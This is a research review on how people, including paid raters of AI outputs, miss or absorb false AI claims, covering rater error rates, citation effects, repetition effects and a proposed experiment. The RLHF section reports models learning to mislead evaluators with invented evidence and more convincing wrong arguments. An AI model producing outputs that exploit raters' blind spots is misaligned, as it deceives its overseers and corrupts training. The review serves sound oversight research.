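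A model can also decline to answer, which gives the user no false answer to remember and leaves her to search her own memory. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment that compares refusals with true and false AI answers to the same general questions. Some refusals include a reason, either that the model lacks relevant information or that its information conflicts.

The payments in the film studies worked a little like a warning because they gave people a reason to be careful. When Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the payments only at the start, people with access to AI almost never declined to answer. When the researchers included a reminder with every question, participants with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. The two studies differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the story experiments, in which a reminder at every sentence helped and a single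 warning did not. Even with the reminders, people who could consult the AI got 16% of the answers right, compared with 27% for paid participants who could not.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

A chatbot's ability to answer a particular person's reasons can also help correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot reply to those reasons with counterarguments. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports that these conversations reduced belief in the theories by 22%, and that the reduction lasted. The effect disappeared when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade without giving counterevidence.

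Like the specific warnings about history films, these replies supplied the facts. A chatbot can do this for any claim a user raises, whereas no teacher could prepare warnings for every claim in advance. The benefit depends on the chatbot having the facts right.

Rani and colleagues asked whether people also learn to spot false claims without a chatbot's help. For a month, 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. They were 21% more accurate on average with the chatbot's help. Without it, they were 15.3% less accurate on new items in week 4 than at the start.

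Before the experiment began, the researchers had removed the items that their system misclassified, so participants were relying on a chatbot that was very likely to be right. That gave them good reason to defer to it and little reason to practise judging for themselves. Because the news items were new to them, the decline was in their skill at spotting fabrications, not in their use of facts they already knew. The chatbot also may not have caused the decline, because all 67 participants used it and some may have become less careful as the month went on. A comparison group that judged the same news alone for a month would show how much of the decline came from relying on AI.

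## What this means for people who rate long AI texts

Developers use the judgements of raters, people paid to assess AI outputs, to train and test language models. A rater who misses a false claim can therefore spread the mistake further than a chatbot user, who may mislead only herself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model until its outputs score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses because it learns what people approved rather than what was true.

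Raters often see two answers and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that A contains a false detail and B doesn't. A rater who notices the error always chooses B, but one who misses it chooses A 70% of the time, because the extra detail makes A look more helpful. If raters miss the error 40% of the time, A wins 28% of the comparisons and scores 0.94 below B. If they miss it 80% of the time, A wins 56% and scores 0.24 above B, so training pushes the model towards the false answer. This happens whenever the miss rate is above about 71%. Even if the average miss rate is lower, raters miss some kinds of error far more often than others, and training would favour those kinds.

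### How many errors raters miss

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked 475 people recruited online to check sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The raters could search the web and checked about 25 sentences an hour. They judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for an AI system built for the task. Using the majority verdict on each sentence raised the human figure to 80.6%. Rejecting a true sentence and accepting a false one both counted as errors, so these percentages don't measure how often raters missed false claims.

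Specialists also struggled with longer and more technical texts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check reports that AI research tools had written to answer the students' own research questions. The students had all published in the field, chose the reports they felt surest of, and knew that their full pay depended on their performance on hidden test claims. They classified 60.8% of those claims correctly.

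The researchers had planted an error in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The students got about 56 claims wrong, which means they missed roughly 33 to 56 of the planted errors (28% to 47%), depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they also got wrong. Some of these misses probably came from ignorance or an incomplete search rather than knowledge neglect, since checking one claim can require several papers that a student has never read.

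Raters also miss errors when they have everything they need to catch them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked summaries that earlier annotators had compared with their source documents. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. Of 500 summaries the annotators had labelled consistent with the source, 128 contained errors. The number of known errors in the whole collection rose from 1,627 to 2,131, which still leaves out any that both the people and the model missed.

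Two careful people may not find the same errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked errors in the same summaries. Even by the more lenient of two measures, their agreement about where the errors were scored between 0.28 and 0.34, where 1 means complete agreement.

### What makes errors harder to catch

Confident wording makes raters less likely to report factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to sound either authoritative or unsure. They then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful check of a sample. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger when the text sounded authoritative. Hosking and his co-authors admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

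They also found that a factual error lowered an answer's overall quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. More assertive answers tended to receive higher scores (correlation 0.68). A false answer can therefore get a good rating even if the rater would have found the error if asked to look for one.

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval (RLHF) makes errors more convincing. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but it made evaluators accept more of the wrong outputs.

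| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. After RLHF, the models' invented evidence was more persuasive and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The models were small and are now several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often raters miss errors today. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce errors that raters are likely to miss, even if nobody intends it.

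The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too much for most people to read closely in three minutes. But everyone had the same limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the problem came from haste. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the outputs produced after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and still made more mistakes. More time also made things worse in the story experiments, where readers didn't use it to check facts. No realistic limit would be enough for long reports. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that one difficult claim could take hours to check, and a report may contain hundreds.

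In the same pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then did worse as the session went on, but the pilot was not a controlled comparison of long and short texts. Most research on length measures which answers people prefer. *SciArena* (2025) describes a website where researchers vote between two AI answers to scientific questions. Length had a coefficient of 0.141 on that site, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general users, and 0.33 on Search Arena, which compares AI systems that search the web. In the Bradley–Terry model, a one-unit advantage in length would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote from 50% to about 54% at the lowest of these values and 58% at the highest.

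Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes and found that length had no reliable effect on votes after controlling for differences in the answers' content. In a second collection, with only 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, length had a large effect. So experts don't always favour longer answers, but neither result shows how many more errors they miss when answers are longer.

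Subject knowledge helps, though perhaps only within a narrow field. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, a specialist in one branch of language-model research was often slower and less accurate when checking a report on another branch. A very small medical example also suggests that knowledge helps. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited AI-written drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the entry, and the least experienced left it in.

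### Whether critiques and sources help

Jain and colleagues also gave raters different parts of their AI system's work. They analysed 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI was right about 60% of the time, and unaided raters 69.3%. Raters' accuracy reliably improved, to 73.3%, only when they were given search results with selected quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

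The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI had reached the right verdict, and did not reduce it when the AI had reached the wrong one. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but made raters reliably less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged. This happened even though the researchers had warned raters in several places that the material could mislead them.

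By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now reduced their accuracy.

Huang and colleagues got a much better result from AI verdicts with reasons. Their PhD students reviewed the work of three successively stronger AI checkers, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Their percentages for the first review correspond to the following numbers of claims:

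| Student's first judgement | AI's verdict | Claims | Student right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |

The AI helped students correct 32 wrong judgements and led them to abandon only 4 correct ones. No group reviewed the claims again without AI, so a second look could explain some of the improvement. Students corrected none of the 16 judgements that both they and the AI got wrong, which is evidence against that explanation, but they had little reason to reconsider a claim when the AI agreed with them.

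The two studies' results probably differ because of how accurate the AI was and when people saw its verdict. The first AI checker in Huang's study was right about 73% of the time, well above the students, while Jain's AI was less accurate than the raters on the sentences in question. The students had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide first. They also describe mixed results for CriticGPT, an AI critic that did better than individual people but no better with human partners than alone.

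Some projects save time by having people check only what an AI has flagged. The annotators for *Counsel* (2026), for example, reviewed the passages that AI judges had marked as faulty. This kind of review shows how many flags are correct, but nobody looks for the errors that the judges missed.

People who review AI suggestions also tend to adopt them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts with or without suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate a model, its score on some categories was as much as 0.56 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks were subjective, so the experiment doesn't show how many factual errors people would let through.

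Links to sources help only if raters check whether the source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) found that voters on its platform favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no reliable effect on votes. The researchers who voted on SciArena, by contrast, preferred correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues found that expert judges liked a wider range of sources but fewer citations, and marked answers down when the citations didn't match the reference list.

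In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, sources alone were also the most useful aid for ordinary users. When the AI was wrong, adding only sources to its answer raised users' accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%, while adding only an explanation lowered it to 17.2%.

### When a missed claim comes back

A rater who misses a false claim in one output may come to believe it. If another output repeats the claim, that text will then seem to agree with what she knows. Let $p$ be the chance that a rater accepts a false claim the first time she reads it, and $q$ the chance that she accepts it in a later text after missing it once. The carry-over from the first text is $q-p$.

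In an invented example, $p$ is 40% and $q$ is 55%, so the carry-over is 15 percentage points. Of 100 raters, 40 accept the claim in the first text, and 22 of those 40 accept it again in the second. Without the carry-over, 16 would. If the claim appears in five texts and $q$ stays at 55%, the chance that a rater accepts it every time is $0.40 \times 0.55^4$, or 3.7%, compared with 1.0% without the carry-over.

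But $q$ can be higher than $p$ even if nobody adopts the claim from reading it, because the raters who miss it once are often those who know least about the subject. Suppose that half of the raters have a 20% chance of accepting the claim each time they see it, and the other half have a 60% chance. The average is still 40%. Of the 40 raters who miss the claim in the first text, 10 come from the better-informed half and 30 from the other half. On average, these 40 have a 50% chance of accepting it again. So 10 of the 15 points would come from differences between raters, and only 5 from having read the claim before.

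In general, if $\theta$ is each rater's own chance of accepting the claim and reading it changes nothing, the apparent carry-over is

$$q-p=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p}$$

A knowledge check would reduce this spread but not remove it.

The closest evidence on people who evaluate content for a living comes from a study of content moderators, who decide which posts a website should remove (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*). In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. They later judged 48.5% of these headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of new ones, so their profession did not protect them from the effect of repetition. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated accuracy at the first reading instead,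 and for this group repetition no longer made false headlines more believable.

That average doesn't rule out a carry-over, because it combines moderators who first accepted a false headline with those who rejected it. In the invented example, suppose that only 3 of the 60 raters who catch the claim accept it later. The number of raters who accept it then falls from 40 of 100 in the first text to 25 in the second, even though missing the claim once made raters more likely to accept it again.

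### How far the story experiments apply

Raters may be safer than readers of stories, mainly because they have to evaluate the text. Rating accuracy protected both the moderators and people who read statements about well-known facts, and students who corrected a story with a pencil adopted few of the errors they marked. Many raters can also look things up, which participants in most story experiments could not, and checking single sentences with a search engine is close to professional fact-checking.

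Other raters compare two long answers and say which is better overall. Accuracy is only one of the things they consider, and it had little weight in the scores that Hosking and colleagues collected. Knowing that some outputs are false may not help much either. Ye and colleagues found that a warning before people first read the statements didn't reliably change the illusory truth effect, which was 0.34 standard deviations with a warning and 0.44 without. Raters also have to find the errors themselves, and most of the errors that remained after students corrected a story came from claims they had missed. Raters who judge many answers to similar questions may also see a false claim more often than a reader of one story.

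Raters often judge claims about subjects they don't know, which also weakens the comparison with the story experiments. They probably miss more errors as a result, but many of those misses will not be knowledge neglect, because the raters didn't know enough to reject the claims. The experiments therefore apply best to a rater who reads long answers about a familiar subject and gives only an overall verdict.

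### An experiment with raters

None of these studies measured all three things an experiment could: what raters knew beforehand, which errors they missed, and what they later believed. Two weeks before the rating task, raters would take a knowledge check like the one in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, with the relevant facts scattered among many others. They would then judge long AI texts and mark every false claim they noticed. Some would read a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and others would read a neutral version.

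In a later text, the experimenters would randomly show raters who had missed the error either "Sydney" again or a new error, "Melbourne". Since both groups had missed the same error, their knowledge and care would be equal on average. Other raters, who had seen neither error, would be used to measure how readily people accept each name the first time they read it. If the first group accepted "Sydney" more often than the second accepted "Melbourne", and the gap was larger than the names' difference in plausibility could explain, the extra acceptances would be due to having read "Sydney" before.

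A few days later, everyone would be asked to name the capital of Australia from memory. Comparing the answers of people who read the false version with those of people who read the neutral one would show how often readers adopted false claims. The comparison would include only facts they had known with confidence at the start.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If 200 raters each read errors about 10 facts they knew and missed 30% of the errors, they would miss 600 in total, or 300 for each version of the later text. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or more if some raters are much more careless than others. The experiment would probably detect a carry-over of 12 points, but could easily miss one of 5.
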